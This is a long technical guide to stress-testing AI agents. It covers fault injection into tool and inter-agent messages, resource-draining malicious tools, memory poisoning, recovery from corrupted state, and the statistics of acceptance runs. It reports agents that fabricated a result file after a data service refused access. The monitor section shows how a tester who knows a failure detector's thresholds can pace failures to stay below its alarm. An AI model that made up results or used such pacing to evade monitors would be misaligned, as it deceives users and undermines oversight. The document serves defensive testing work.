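Iannillo and colleagues counted real incidents to weight the faults for their tool MCP-Injector, which sits between an agent and its tools and alters the replies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through MCP, and filtering left 57,240 discussion threads. A language model labelled each thread with the kind of failure and its persistence, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand as a check.

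About three-quarters of the threads described no failure at all. Another 13,824 had a clear kind and persistence, and their proportions set the mix:

| Kind of fault | Share | Persistence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error message | 71.2% | Permanent | 91.3% |
| A reply with wrong or malformed content | 19.1% | Intermittent | 8.0% |
| A late or missing reply | 9.7% | Transient | 0.75% |

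People are more likely to report a fault that is still there when they write, so these threads overrepresent permanent faults. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the mix of faults as a stress profile rather than an estimate of failure rates in service. A company with its own call logs could do better by counting failed calls instead of complaints.

The experiment combined 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks (the software that runs the loop between model and tools), three conditions and three repetitions, for 1,350 runs. In one condition, the agent worked without the injector. In another, the injector passed every reply through unchanged, which checked that its presence alone did no harm. In the third, the injector introduced faults.

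The agents didn't receive the planned mix of faults. The injector's log records 1,905 fired faults, of which only nine were transient or intermittent. A permanent fault fired on every call once the injector selected it, while an intermittent one fired on at most a tenth of calls, and half of the faulted runs made no more than two calls. No fault fired in 55 of the 450 faulted runs. The study therefore provides good evidence about lasting faults but almost none about short ones. Testers who set fault probabilities should also check which faults actually occurred.

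### Runs that finish with bad answers

Across the six combinations of model and framework, the agents finished 88% to 97% of runs with injected faults and 95% to 100% without them. Their average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were injected. An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have seen the small drop in completed runs but missed the much larger drop in task scores.

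Most agents carried on after a fault. They tried a different tool after 57% of failed calls, stopped using tools and wrote an answer anyway after 22%, and called the same tool again after 21%. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the model never identified a fault as permanent and usually attributed it to a badly formatted request.

In a comparison of two models from the same family, the one with 120 billion parameters coped no better with faults than the one with 20 billion. The larger model finished slightly fewer runs under faults, but about half of that gap already existed without faults and the rest could be chance. Both models kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, though the margin of error was wide enough to hide a moderate advantage for either. The larger model also received more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9), and the limit on context length may have hurt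 it more because it wrote longer outputs. The result is a reason to repeat the test after a model upgrade, since a more capable model may not tolerate faults better.

The researchers sorted the faulted runs into six categories, including "graceful degradation" and "catastrophic completion". They give no numerical rule for graceful degradation, only examples. In one, an agent reported that it could not search a map service and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. In an example of catastrophic completion, an agent apologised for being unable to run its fortune-telling tools, and it also scored zero. The two replies differ little in practice, and neither misled the user.

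An acceptance test needs a firmer rule, such as the refund agent's conditions for a safe handover. The map agent's reply would not meet those conditions, because the agent had nobody to pass the request to.

### Quiet faults and loud faults

A fault that leaves a plausible reply often does more harm than one that produces an error message, which gives the agent something to react to. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that injects twelve types of fault into tool replies. Averaged over five agent configurations, agents passed 8.6 to 10 of 10 tests when a tool failed to execute properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned poor data.

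AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool released in 2026, intercepts the replies that an agent receives from its language model and injects faults into them. It offers 65 settings, most of which combine six types of fault with four timings: once, on every call, on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls only. In its developers' tests of five agent systems with four models, agents usually retried after server errors and timeouts, but passed cut-off replies along as if they were complete. Cut-off replies did the most damage, and existing diagnostic methods identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time.

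The effect of faults depended heavily on the design of the agent system. On one set of programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, faults lowered the success rate by an average of 49 percentage points in a system that passes work down a fixed pipeline, and by 18 to 24 points in three systems whose agents debate or revise their work. In the developers' published figures, the pipeline always ranked last, but the debating system ranked third with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and first with GPT-5.2. This contradicts their statement that the ranking of systems was identical for all four models.

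The timing of a fault mattered most in the pipeline systems, where one early fault injected by AgentChaos lowered success by up to 83.87%. A tester should therefore inject the same fault at the beginning, middle and end of a task.

*ReliabilityBench* provides some evidence in the other direction, because incomplete replies were not especially harmful in its tests. The tests cover 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two models, two agent designs and two runs of each combination. With a separate comparison of fault types, the total is 1,280 runs. The benchmark measures success by the final state of the records, which is more reliable than a language model's opinion. In the comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete replies and 93.75% with rate-limit errors.

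But each of those percentages comes from 80 runs, so they represent one, two and five failures. The tasks were also short, and both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026. Rewording the requests, adding irrelevant details or correcting them midway had a clearer effect, lowering Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. These changes produce no error message either, and a tester who varies only the tools' behaviour will miss them.

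### Faults in messages between agents

Multi-agent systems can also fail in the messages between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, cut short or altered these messages in 100 tasks, including online shopping, office work and software repair. They used three models and three layouts. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a hierarchy, a supervisor delegates work and checks the result. The "flat" layout is a chain in which the worker's evidence also goes directly to the agent that makes the decision.

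Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in task failure, partly because strict scoring counted some tasks as failures when the answer was right but its supporting evidence was missing. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, and zero when the final evidence never arrived.

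Layout affected success under faults far more than the choice of model did, but the flat layout had an extra route that carried a copy of the evidence from before the injector altered it. Under faults, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the chain in 3.3% and the hierarchy in 3.2%. In a matched set of runs, switching to the flat layout turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while switching models did so for at most 4.5%. In a smaller test where the fault hit every route, none of the 18 flat runs succeeded.

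The tester should apply each fault to retries and backup routes as well as to the original message, because a network fault in service will also affect retries. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted only the first handover of evidence in the chain, checking the evidence and fetching it again restored all 18 runs, but it restored none when they corrupted the repeat deliveries too.

The study also suggests that no single fault is the worst for every task, so a tester who reuses the harshest fault from one application might choose the mildest for another. In the flat layout, altered evidence caused failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing evidence caused failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and 100% of software repairs.

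### The form in which an error arrives

An agent may also react differently to the same error depending on where it appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models. One of their tests used errors that no retry could fix, such as a missing permission, where the right action is to stop and tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B did so in these shares of cases:

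| How the error reached the model | Correct stops |
|---|---|
| As the tool's ordinary reply | 95% |
| As a note with advice to stop, with the failed call deleted from the conversation | 2% |
| As the same note in a new user message, with the failed call kept | 100% |

Both notes gave the same advice. Only the Llama models collapsed, and when Woo and colleagues excluded the two worst affected, the average difference between the notes almost disappeared.

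They then built the better form into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a public benchmark with tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the Loud/Quiet benchmark. In a small test where a data service refused access to a coding agent, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with this form. Without it, the agent made up a result file in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another.

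A tester who writes error messages into the conversation may be testing a different agent from the one that will be deployed. It is safer to make the tool itself fail and let the production software format the error. An update to that software can change how the agent recovers, so it should trigger a retest even if the model stays the same. The test should also cover any retry advice the software adds automatically, because following it could cause duplicate refunds.

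### Input that drains resources

Some attacks aim to make a system expensive to run. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a malicious tool made the agents calling it produce 65 to 658 times as many output tokens per request as usual, across six models and two sets of tasks. In 76% to 96% of requests, the agent ran up the cost and still gave the right answer, so checking answers alone would have missed most of the attacks. Safety monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3%.

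For a budget, the final token count matters more than how many times it multiplied. Mistral Large had the largest multiple, 658, partly because it started at only 87 tokens before reaching 57,255. Seed-32B used only 65 times as many tokens as at the start, but its total was higher, rising from 1,298 to 85,037.

The experiments also favoured the attacker in some ways. Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent, tools with canned replies, and requests that needed only one tool. The attacker controlled that tool, though a company that runs all its own tools might prevent this. Results for longer tasks in commercial products could be higher or lower.

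Hard limits on tokens and calls capped the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limits allowed. Suppose an ordinary request costs $0.02 and the limit is $0.50 per request. An attacker who affects 10,000 requests can raise the total cost from $200 to $5,000 without exceeding the limit on any of them. Without reproducing the attack, the tester can simulate many requests reaching their limits at once and check that a shared spending limit stops the total from growing.

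The test should measure service for other customers at the same time. In the experiments, an unrelated task on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed during the attack.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and helps testers compare versions of a system, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. In the resource-draining experiments, a single handwritten attack succeeded on average in 61% of requests on one set of tasks. When a program searched for better variants under the same restrictions, the average rose to 84%. For one model, it rose from 51% to 81%. A tester who used only the handwritten attack would have underestimated the danger, even though the developers had not yet adapted their defences to that attack.

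The gap probably widens once developers know which attacks are in the set, because they can block those attacks, by accident or on purpose, without fixing the underlying weakness. Attackers can then adapt too. In one case, a simple change to the images undid part of the protection that an adapting classifier got from averaged weights.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 95% chance in 300. Attackers who learn from their failures should need fewer attempts.

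Fixed attacks still work well as regression tests, which check that an old weakness has not returned. For acceptance testing, the tester should also search for new attacks and repeat that search after every fix, because rerunning the old attacks shows only that the developers fixed the weaknesses they already knew about.

### What to tell the tester about the monitor

An adaptive tester, who changes the attack after seeing the response, should know what the monitor measures, its thresholds, the time window it covers and how its counters reset. The tester also needs to know what happens after an alarm and which outcomes count as a breach, so that the search for attacks has a defined goal.

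A tester who knows a detector's rule can design failures that it misses. For example, the cumulative-sum detector for tool failures adds 2.30 to its sum for each failure, subtracts 0.20 for each success, and raises an alarm at 5. If 8% of calls fail at random, which is four times the normal rate, the detector raises the alarm after fewer than 100 calls on average. But a tester who knows this rule and controls the tool can repeat a cycle of two failures, which bring the sum to about 4.6, and 23 successes, which bring it back to zero. This cycle also makes 8% of calls fail, but it never triggers the alarm.

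Some real attackers will get this information from former staff, from published code, or by probing the system for months. The tester has perhaps two weeks, so telling them the thresholds makes up for some of the missing time. If the budget allows, a second tester can work without the information. If only the informed tester succeeds, the defence depends on secrecy, and the customer can decide whether that is acceptable.

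A tester who knows the rules should still have only the access that the expected attacker would have. If that attacker is a customer, the tester should send messages as a customer and have no access to the monitor's settings or the payment system. Testers can then report exactly what the agent withstood, for example: "Three testers who knew every threshold but had only a customer's access made 2,000 attempts over two weeks and caused no unauthorised refund."

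## Checking that state is intact and that the system recovers

A finding that testers caused no unauthorised refund is only as reliable as the records behind it. If the agent produced those records, the fault under test may have damaged them too, so testers need evidence from outside the system. They also need to keep collecting it for some time after the stress ends.

### Why the system's own log is not enough

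Suppose the refund agent sends a $40 refund and crashes before it logs the result. Its log contains no refund, but the customer has the money. If the agent instead assumes that an unanswered request succeeded, the log may contain a refund that never happened. Neither log contradicts itself, so reading the log alone won't reveal the error. An attacker who controls the agent can also alter any log the agent can write to.

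An independent record is a log of what happened, kept where the system under test cannot change it. The payment provider already has one for refunds. In a test with simulated tools, the tester can have each tool write its own log. That log should list completed payments rather than requests, because a request can get lost on the way.

The tester can then check invariants, which are conditions that hold in every correct state. The refund agent might have these:

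- The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid.
- Every refund in the provider's records matches exactly one approved request.
- Every entry in the agent's memory has a known source.

Invariants catch only errors that someone anticipated. To look for others, the tester can save everything in the state inventory before and after the stress, then account for every difference. This takes time because a working agent constantly changes its own files. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run on a user's own computer. The operating system could record each change and trace it to the agent, but general-purpose detectors either flagged much of the agent's legitimate activity or covered only some of the attacks. A harmful update to a memory file can use the same program, file and operation as a useful one.

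The differences are easier to interpret with a clean twin, a second copy of the system that starts from the same snapshot and handles the same ordinary requests without the stress. Each copy needs its own database and tools, or one will affect the other. After the stress, the tester gives both copies the same new requests and compares their answers, actions and state. A false memory that had no effect during the stress may change an answer to one of these requests.

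A language model's output varies from run to run, so even two clean twins will differ a little. If two clean twins act differently on 3 of 100 new requests, and the stressed copy and a clean twin differ on 14, chance probably accounts for only a few of the 14, and the tester should investigate them all. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) applies the same idea to ordinary computing. It runs replicas of a program and treats a difference between their memories as a sign of corruption. Comparing twins won't reveal a mistake that both copies make, so the tester still needs to check the invariants.

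### A study of interrupted tool actions

The lost $40 refund is an interrupted action. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested several safeguards against such interruptions, including these three:

- Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect. Typically, the runtime (the software that carries out the agent's calls) gives each action a unique key, and the target system ignores a key it has already processed.
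- An action ledger is a durable list of the actions that the runtime is about to take, has started and has finished. It is separate from any accounting ledger.
- Reconciliation means checking the target's records after a failure to find out what happened, then updating the action ledger to match.

Xu collected 96 responses from two models to 24 invented cases and replayed them, so no model ran during the trials. The actions were to add an alert, update a support ticket or move a case from one status to another. A separate database recorded every change at the target, which gave Xu an independent record. The study comprised 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. On each platform, 4,000 trials had no faults, 2,250 were the main fault trials, 1,075 tested designs with safeguards removed, and 188 were dedicated to recovery. There were ten classes of fault:

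| Injected fault | Main outcomes of interest |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated authorisation | Unauthorised actions |
| Crash after the runtime reserves an action | Lost actions, recovery |
| Crash just before the action takes effect | Lost actions, recovery |
| Reply lost or delayed after the action takes effect | Repeats, ambiguity, recovery |
| Crash after the effect but before the final ledger entry | Effects missing from the ledger |
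| Error while saving evidence | Missing or corrupt evidence |
| Failure to write the final ledger entry | Effects missing from the ledger, recovery |
| Pause, resumption or sudden stop | Wrongly blocked actions, recovery |
| Second delivery of the same request | Repeats |
| Tampering with evidence | Detection, false alarms |

Xu compared a full design with three simpler ones, and with versions of the full design that each lacked one safeguard or group of safeguards. An effect counts as orphaned if it occurred at the target but the action ledger has no final entry for it. These are the main results, which were the same on both platforms:

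| Outcome | Full design | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 in the design that fails open |
| Repeated effects after a crash or second delivery | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler design |
| Orphaned effects | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Ambiguous outcomes after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
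| Tampering detected | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 without sealed evidence |

The count of 170 is partly a result of how orphaned effects are defined, because a runtime without a ledger has nowhere to record a final entry. The drop in successful recoveries is more informative.

### Why preventing duplicates is not recovery

The version without the ledger and the version without reconciliation both still used idempotency at the target, and neither repeated an action. But after each of the 100 crashes that followed an effect, the version without reconciliation couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

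In the refund example, a key stops the provider from paying the same $40 twice, but the agent still doesn't know whether the provider has paid at all. Until someone finds out, the agent can't close the request or give the customer a correct answer. If it hands the request to a clerk, the clerk may issue a second refund by hand under a new key, and the customer gets $80. If the crash came before the payment, the customer still has no refund, because the key only blocks duplicates.

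Some targets return the original result when a key is repeated, so a retry also serves as reconciliation. The tester should check whether the target does this and how long it keeps each key.

A target can also block repeats without keys. In a later set of trials with lost or delayed replies, Xu found repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials with each simpler design. Every trial that added an alert or updated a ticket had a repeat, but no trial that changed a case's status did, because the target checked the old status first and rejected the second attempt. A shop could similarly allow a full refund only while an order is marked as paid.

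The full design runs at about one-seventh the speed of the design that fails open. It completed 42 operations a second on Linux, compared with 319, and 3.0 on Windows, compared with 20.6. Rejecting invalid authorisation had no measurable effect on speed, while durable logging roughly halved it. When injected errors stopped the runtime from saving evidence, the full design left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action as finished without evidence. A designer who adopts this rule needs enough staff to resolve those cases.

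Xu built the runtime, the target and the independent record, and reused the same 24 cases throughout. The matching results on two platforms show that one implementation behaves consistently, but they are not independent confirmation. The target also honoured its keys, and a tester should verify that a real payment system does the same.

### How poisoned memory outlives an attack

An agent's long-term memory can be corrupt even if every action in the ledger is correct. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the account details but leaves out the expiry date. On 13 July, it pays an invoice into the obsolete account, although nobody has sent it anything harmful since it read the PDF. The example involves an attacker, but an honest supplier's document could cause the same error.

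Memory poisoning is the deliberate version of this. An attacker can do it through a document, a web page, a tool's reply or an ordinary conversation. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes MINJA, a 2025 attack in which carefully written prompts trick an agent into carrying out a malicious plan and saving it for later use. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users through documents, web pages and code repositories. Assistants using GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts.

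Storage alone does no harm, so other researchers have followed the entry further. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, added one malicious instruction to one tool reply, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems. With attack text tuned to each system, these were the results, in per cent:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs where the attack succeeded in the same session | Runs where it succeeded in at least one later session |
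|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 19 | 71 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 4 | 30 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 26 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 10 | 40 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 25 | 67 |

A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the harm. With Graphiti, for example, the attack succeeded in the first session in 4% of runs and in a later session in 30%. The comparison isn't quite even, because runs averaged between seven and eight later sessions, and success in any of them counted.

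A malicious entry can also spread, because an agent that retrieves the instruction and acts on it may save a new memory of what it did. In A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original would not have been enough.

The amount already in memory also matters. In another experiment, the agents started with memories of about 50 harmless conversations. The attack then never succeeded in a later session with Letta, but it still succeeded in 45% of runs with Memora. A tester should therefore fill the memory to the level expected in service before the attack.

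Designers can reduce exposure to memory poisoning by storing and retrieving less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that eager storage and retrieval also help agents with long tasks. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

### Removing a bad entry without losing good ones

Chen, Xie and colleagues tested both attack and repair, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. They then started a separate copy from the same poisoned state and asked the agent to clean up its memory. The agent removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but it did so while keeping all the required good memories in only 56.1%.

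Chen, Xie and colleagues judged these repairs by comparing the stored memory before and after the clean-up, rather than accepting the agent's claim to have deleted something. The results varied greatly between setups. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, repair succeeded in 93% of poisoned cases under one agent program, OpenClaw, but in only 24% under another, Hermes, so a tester can't rely on results for the same memory system in a different product.

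A repair score needs to penalise both leaving the poison in place and deleting everything. *memorywire* (2026) uses a benchmark by the same developers that does this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E + U} \times R.$$

Here $E$ is the share of the poison removed, $U$ measures how much useful memory remains, and $R$ measures how well the repair prevents the poison from returning. Doing nothing gives $E = 0$ and wiping the memory gives $U = 0$, so both score zero. A repair that permanently removes all the poison but loses half the useful memory scores 0.67. Detectors that look for suspicious text scored only 0.036, because the poison consisted of plausible false facts. Restoring earlier versions and tracing each entry to its source worked much better.

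Deleting false memories may not correct a wrong result. In one case in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), three memories contained the same false conclusion, one as raw evidence, one as an observation and one as a short answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still gave the wrong answer. Methods that also reran the affected steps corrected the answer. The tester should therefore check the memory and the result separately.

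Some errors can't be repaired. The benchmark *SecondChance* (2026) starts agents from a saved state that contains one detected error. Before any agent runs, the benchmark's developers record what they could determine about whether the error can be fixed. A tester who does the same can avoid counting an impossible repair as an agent's failure.

### Probe questions before and after the stress

Reading every memory entry is slow, and it doesn't show which entries the agent will use. Probe questions, which have known answers that depend on memory, test directly what the agent uses. For example, a tester might ask the refund agent where to send a refund when the customer's card has expired. The tester asks the same questions before the stress, just after it and after the recovery phase, and also asks the clean twin for comparison.

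The agent may save the probe conversation, which would change the state under test. The tester should therefore ask the questions on a temporary copy and delete it afterwards.

The set should include topics that the hostile input never mentioned. In the experiment with 50 earlier conversations, Yang and colleagues found that poisoning made agents using three of the five memory systems worse at recalling those harmless conversations. The set should also include tasks, because an agent might state the refund policy correctly and still follow a false entry when it handles a refund.

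Probes can miss an entry that the agent retrieves only in certain circumstances. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the malicious instruction word for word, but the search results it gave the agent left the instruction out. A probe would have found nothing wrong, although a different search might have retrieved the instruction later. The tester needs to inspect the stored memory too, starting with entries written during the stress.

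### Removing the stress and continuing to measure

To measure recovery time, the tester removes the stress but keeps sending ordinary requests. Measurement should continue after the fault ends, as an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, an error in automated address records made a database service unreachable in one region late on 19 October 2025. Engineers restored the records at 2:25 the next morning.

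By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its leases, the temporary registrations that let it start virtual machines on those servers. It tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that they expired before it could finish, and each failure added work to the queue. It made no progress until 4:14 am, when engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of its machines. A backlog then slowed the next system in line. Virtual machine launches returned to normal at 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours after the original repair. AWS had no established procedure for this kind of recovery and said it would build a test suite for it.

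The case fits the description of a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021). A temporary trigger overloads the system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported ones.

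### How one retry can sustain an overload

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. It handles them in order of arrival. A client that gets no answer within two seconds retries once. The service doesn't detect when a client has given up, so it also processes abandoned requests.

Now the service stalls for five seconds:

1. During the stall, 3,500 new requests arrive. Those from the first three seconds time out before the stall ends, which adds 2,100 retries. The queue reaches 5,600.
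2. The service resumes at full speed, but the queue takes 5.6 seconds to clear. Every new request therefore times out and causes a retry.
3. Each second brings 700 new requests and 700 retries. The service can process only 1,000 of these 1,400, so the queue grows by 400.
4. After a minute, the queue holds 29,600 requests and the wait is about 30 seconds. The service is fully busy, but every answer arrives too late to be useful.

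The stall is long over, and new requests never exceeded 700 a second. If the stall had lasted one second, the queue would have reached only 700, no requests would have timed out, and the spare capacity of 300 a second would have cleared the queue in under three seconds.

In general, let $L$ be the rate of new requests, $r$ the number of retries per failed request, and $C$ the capacity. When every attempt fails, the service receives $L(1 + r)$ requests a second, so an overload can sustain itself if

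$$L(1 + r) > C.$$

With one retry per request and a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, the service can get stuck at any load above 500. Once it is stuck, cutting the load from 700 to 600 doesn't help, because 1,200 requests still arrive each second, including retries. Cutting the load to 300 reduces arrivals to 600 and shortens the queue by 400 requests a second. After a little over a minute, the wait falls below two seconds, the retries stop, and the operators can restore the normal load.

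Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, found the same behaviour in a simulation. Their server handled 10 requests a second on average and normally received 9.5, with up to three retries for each. After a 200-second spike, the queue was still full 600 seconds later. Cutting the load to 8 requests a second restored service quickly. This small cut was probably enough because the wait in the full queue was only slightly longer than the timeout.

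Better retry rules can prevent the problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends either increasing the wait between retries or handling original requests before retries. In the example, handling original requests first would bring their wait below two seconds about five seconds after the stall. Limiting the queue to 1,000 requests would also work, because no accepted request would then wait more than a second.

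### What to measure during the recovery phase

If a tester turns off all traffic when the stress ends, a service that would stay stuck in real use will seem to recover by itself, because the tester has in effect applied the operators' remedy. The load during recovery should match the busiest ordinary period. At 450 requests a second, the service in the example would receive at most 900 and recover from any stall.

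The tester should vary the length of the trigger too, since a stall that was harmless at one second was harmful at five. Because load tests take a lot of resources, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) suggests first using mathematical models and simulation to find the conditions worth testing.

Total activity is a misleading measure of recovery, because the stuck service was processing 1,000 requests a second. The tester should count the useful answers that arrive in time and record the queue length and the share of requests that are retries.

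A system counts as recovered only after its service has stayed normal for a while. During the AWS outage, health checks on some machines alternated between passing and failing, so the system repeatedly removed working machines and put them back. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a case at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. A tester who took only one reading could have recorded either system as healthy.

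An agent might also fail to recover even without any overload. If its context still contains an hour of error messages, it may avoid a tool that works again. The test should include requests that need the repaired tool, both in sessions that began during the stress and in new ones.

### Choosing a checkpoint from before the corruption

If the state is still wrong after the stress, operators may need to restore a checkpoint. An adapting classifier can return to its original weights, but an agent reset to an empty memory would lose everything useful it had learned. The best choice is the latest checkpoint from before the corruption, because it preserves the most good work.

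Corruption takes time to detect, and the system may save several bad checkpoints in the meantime. If it saves one every $p$ hours and detects corruption within $d$ hours, it should keep at least

$$n = \lceil d/p \rceil + 1$$

checkpoints, where the brackets mean rounding up. With hourly checkpoints and a delay of up to 5.5 hours, up to six may be bad, so the system needs seven. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) gives the simplest case, in which two are enough because the delay is never longer than the interval.

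The delay between an error and its detection often has no upper limit. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that a system with a fixed number of checkpoints may then have no good one left. Suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six hours, and the system keeps the last 24 hourly checkpoints. When an error is detected, the oldest checkpoint is at least 23 hours old, so the chance that all 24 are bad is at most $e^{-23/6}$, or about 2%. Keeping 48 lowers the bound to about 0.04%.

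Aupy and colleagues also consider checking the state for errors, which removes the risk in their model but takes extra time. An agent's operators could check invariants and ask the agent probe questions before saving each checkpoint. These checks can miss a dormant memory, so the system should still keep several older checkpoints.

If nobody knows when the corruption began, operators can test the saved checkpoints. The replication method for detecting soft errors goes back one checkpoint at a time until the error no longer appears. If corruption always persists once it has entered, a binary search is faster and takes six tests for 64 checkpoints. For a dormant memory, a better starting point is the independent record of what the agent read, which shows when it first encountered the suspect document.

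If that record is incomplete, operators can restore a checkpoint from before any possible exposure and replay the later inputs they trust, with outside actions switched off. Alternatively, they can keep the current state and delete the bad entry and everything derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says that operators should roll back all the affected descendants they have found, such as summaries, and then run probes.

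Checkpoints also need protection from the agent. Chen, Denis and colleagues kept backups under a separate account that the agent could not write to. The backups survived a simulated attempt by the compromised agent to destroy them, and restored the files correctly after every type of corruption tested.

Restoring the agent's memory doesn't reverse its actions in the outside world. If operators restore Monday's memory on Wednesday, the agent has no record of Tuesday's refunds and may issue them again. The rollback must therefore exclude the action ledger, and operators should reconcile the ledger with the provider's records before the agent restarts.

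*Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent state included any way to roll back, and none reported the success rate or overhead of recovery from corruption. A customer will probably have to measure these in the acceptance test. The tester can plant a false memory without telling the operators when, and give them only the information they would have in service. The tester then records which checkpoint they choose, whether the rollback removed the false memory and its copies, and how many hours of good work it discarded.

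## Deciding how many runs are needed and reading the result

The tester can tell from a run's records whether that run went well. To decide whether to accept the system, the tester needs enough runs to put an upper bound on how often it could fail in service, and a rule for judging the results.

### What a clean set of runs shows

Suppose the refund agent completes $n$ independent runs without a single duplicate refund. If the true chance of a duplicate refund in any run is $p$, a clean result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

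$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred clean runs therefore support a claim of "below 3%", and it takes 299 to support "below 1%". If one run fails, the tester has to count the ways of getting either no failures or one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

At $p = 1\%$, the smallest $n$ that satisfies this is 473. With two failures, it is 628.

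A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it also rejects many good systems. These are the chances of passing under two plans:

| True failure rate | 299 runs, no failure allowed | 473 runs, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

Testing for rare failures takes far more runs. To show that the refund agent meets its 0.5% limit on false halts, the tester needs 598 ordinary requests without a false halt. The limit on duplicate refunds is zero, and no number of runs can prove that the agent meets it. At 100,000 requests a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 1,000 duplicates daily, and showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a duplicate. For failures this rare, the designer should rely on a limit that software enforces, such as having the payment provider ignore repeated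 requests. The tester can then concentrate on trying to break that limit.

The service floor needs a different calculation, because some failed requests are acceptable. If the agent completes a share $q$ of the test requests, and $q$ is a distance $d$ above the floor, the number of independent requests needed is roughly

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645}{d}\right)^2 q(1-q).$$

Testing whether a system is above the floor takes far fewer requests when its completion rate is well above it. With a floor of 67.2%, an agent that completes 75% of requests needs about 84 requests, but one that completes 70% needs about 725.

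These numbers apply to each level of stress separately. The tester doesn't have to tighten them to account for the six clauses, because a system that breaks one clause has at most a 5% chance of passing that clause, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all six. But having more clauses makes a good system more likely to fail the test through bad luck. If it has a 10% chance of failing each clause this way, and the clauses are independent, it fails the whole test 47% of the time.

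### Stopping early

Continuing to 473 runs after one failure in the first 299, and accepting the system if there are no more failures, gives a bad system two chances to pass. A system that fails on 1% of runs would then pass the test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every run without increasing the chance of error. The tester first chooses two failure rates, one unacceptable and one comfortably low, say 1% and 0.1%. A score starts at 1 and changes after each run according to how well each rate predicted the outcome:

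$$\text{clean run: } \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} = 1.0091, \qquad \text{failure: } \times \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 0.1.$$

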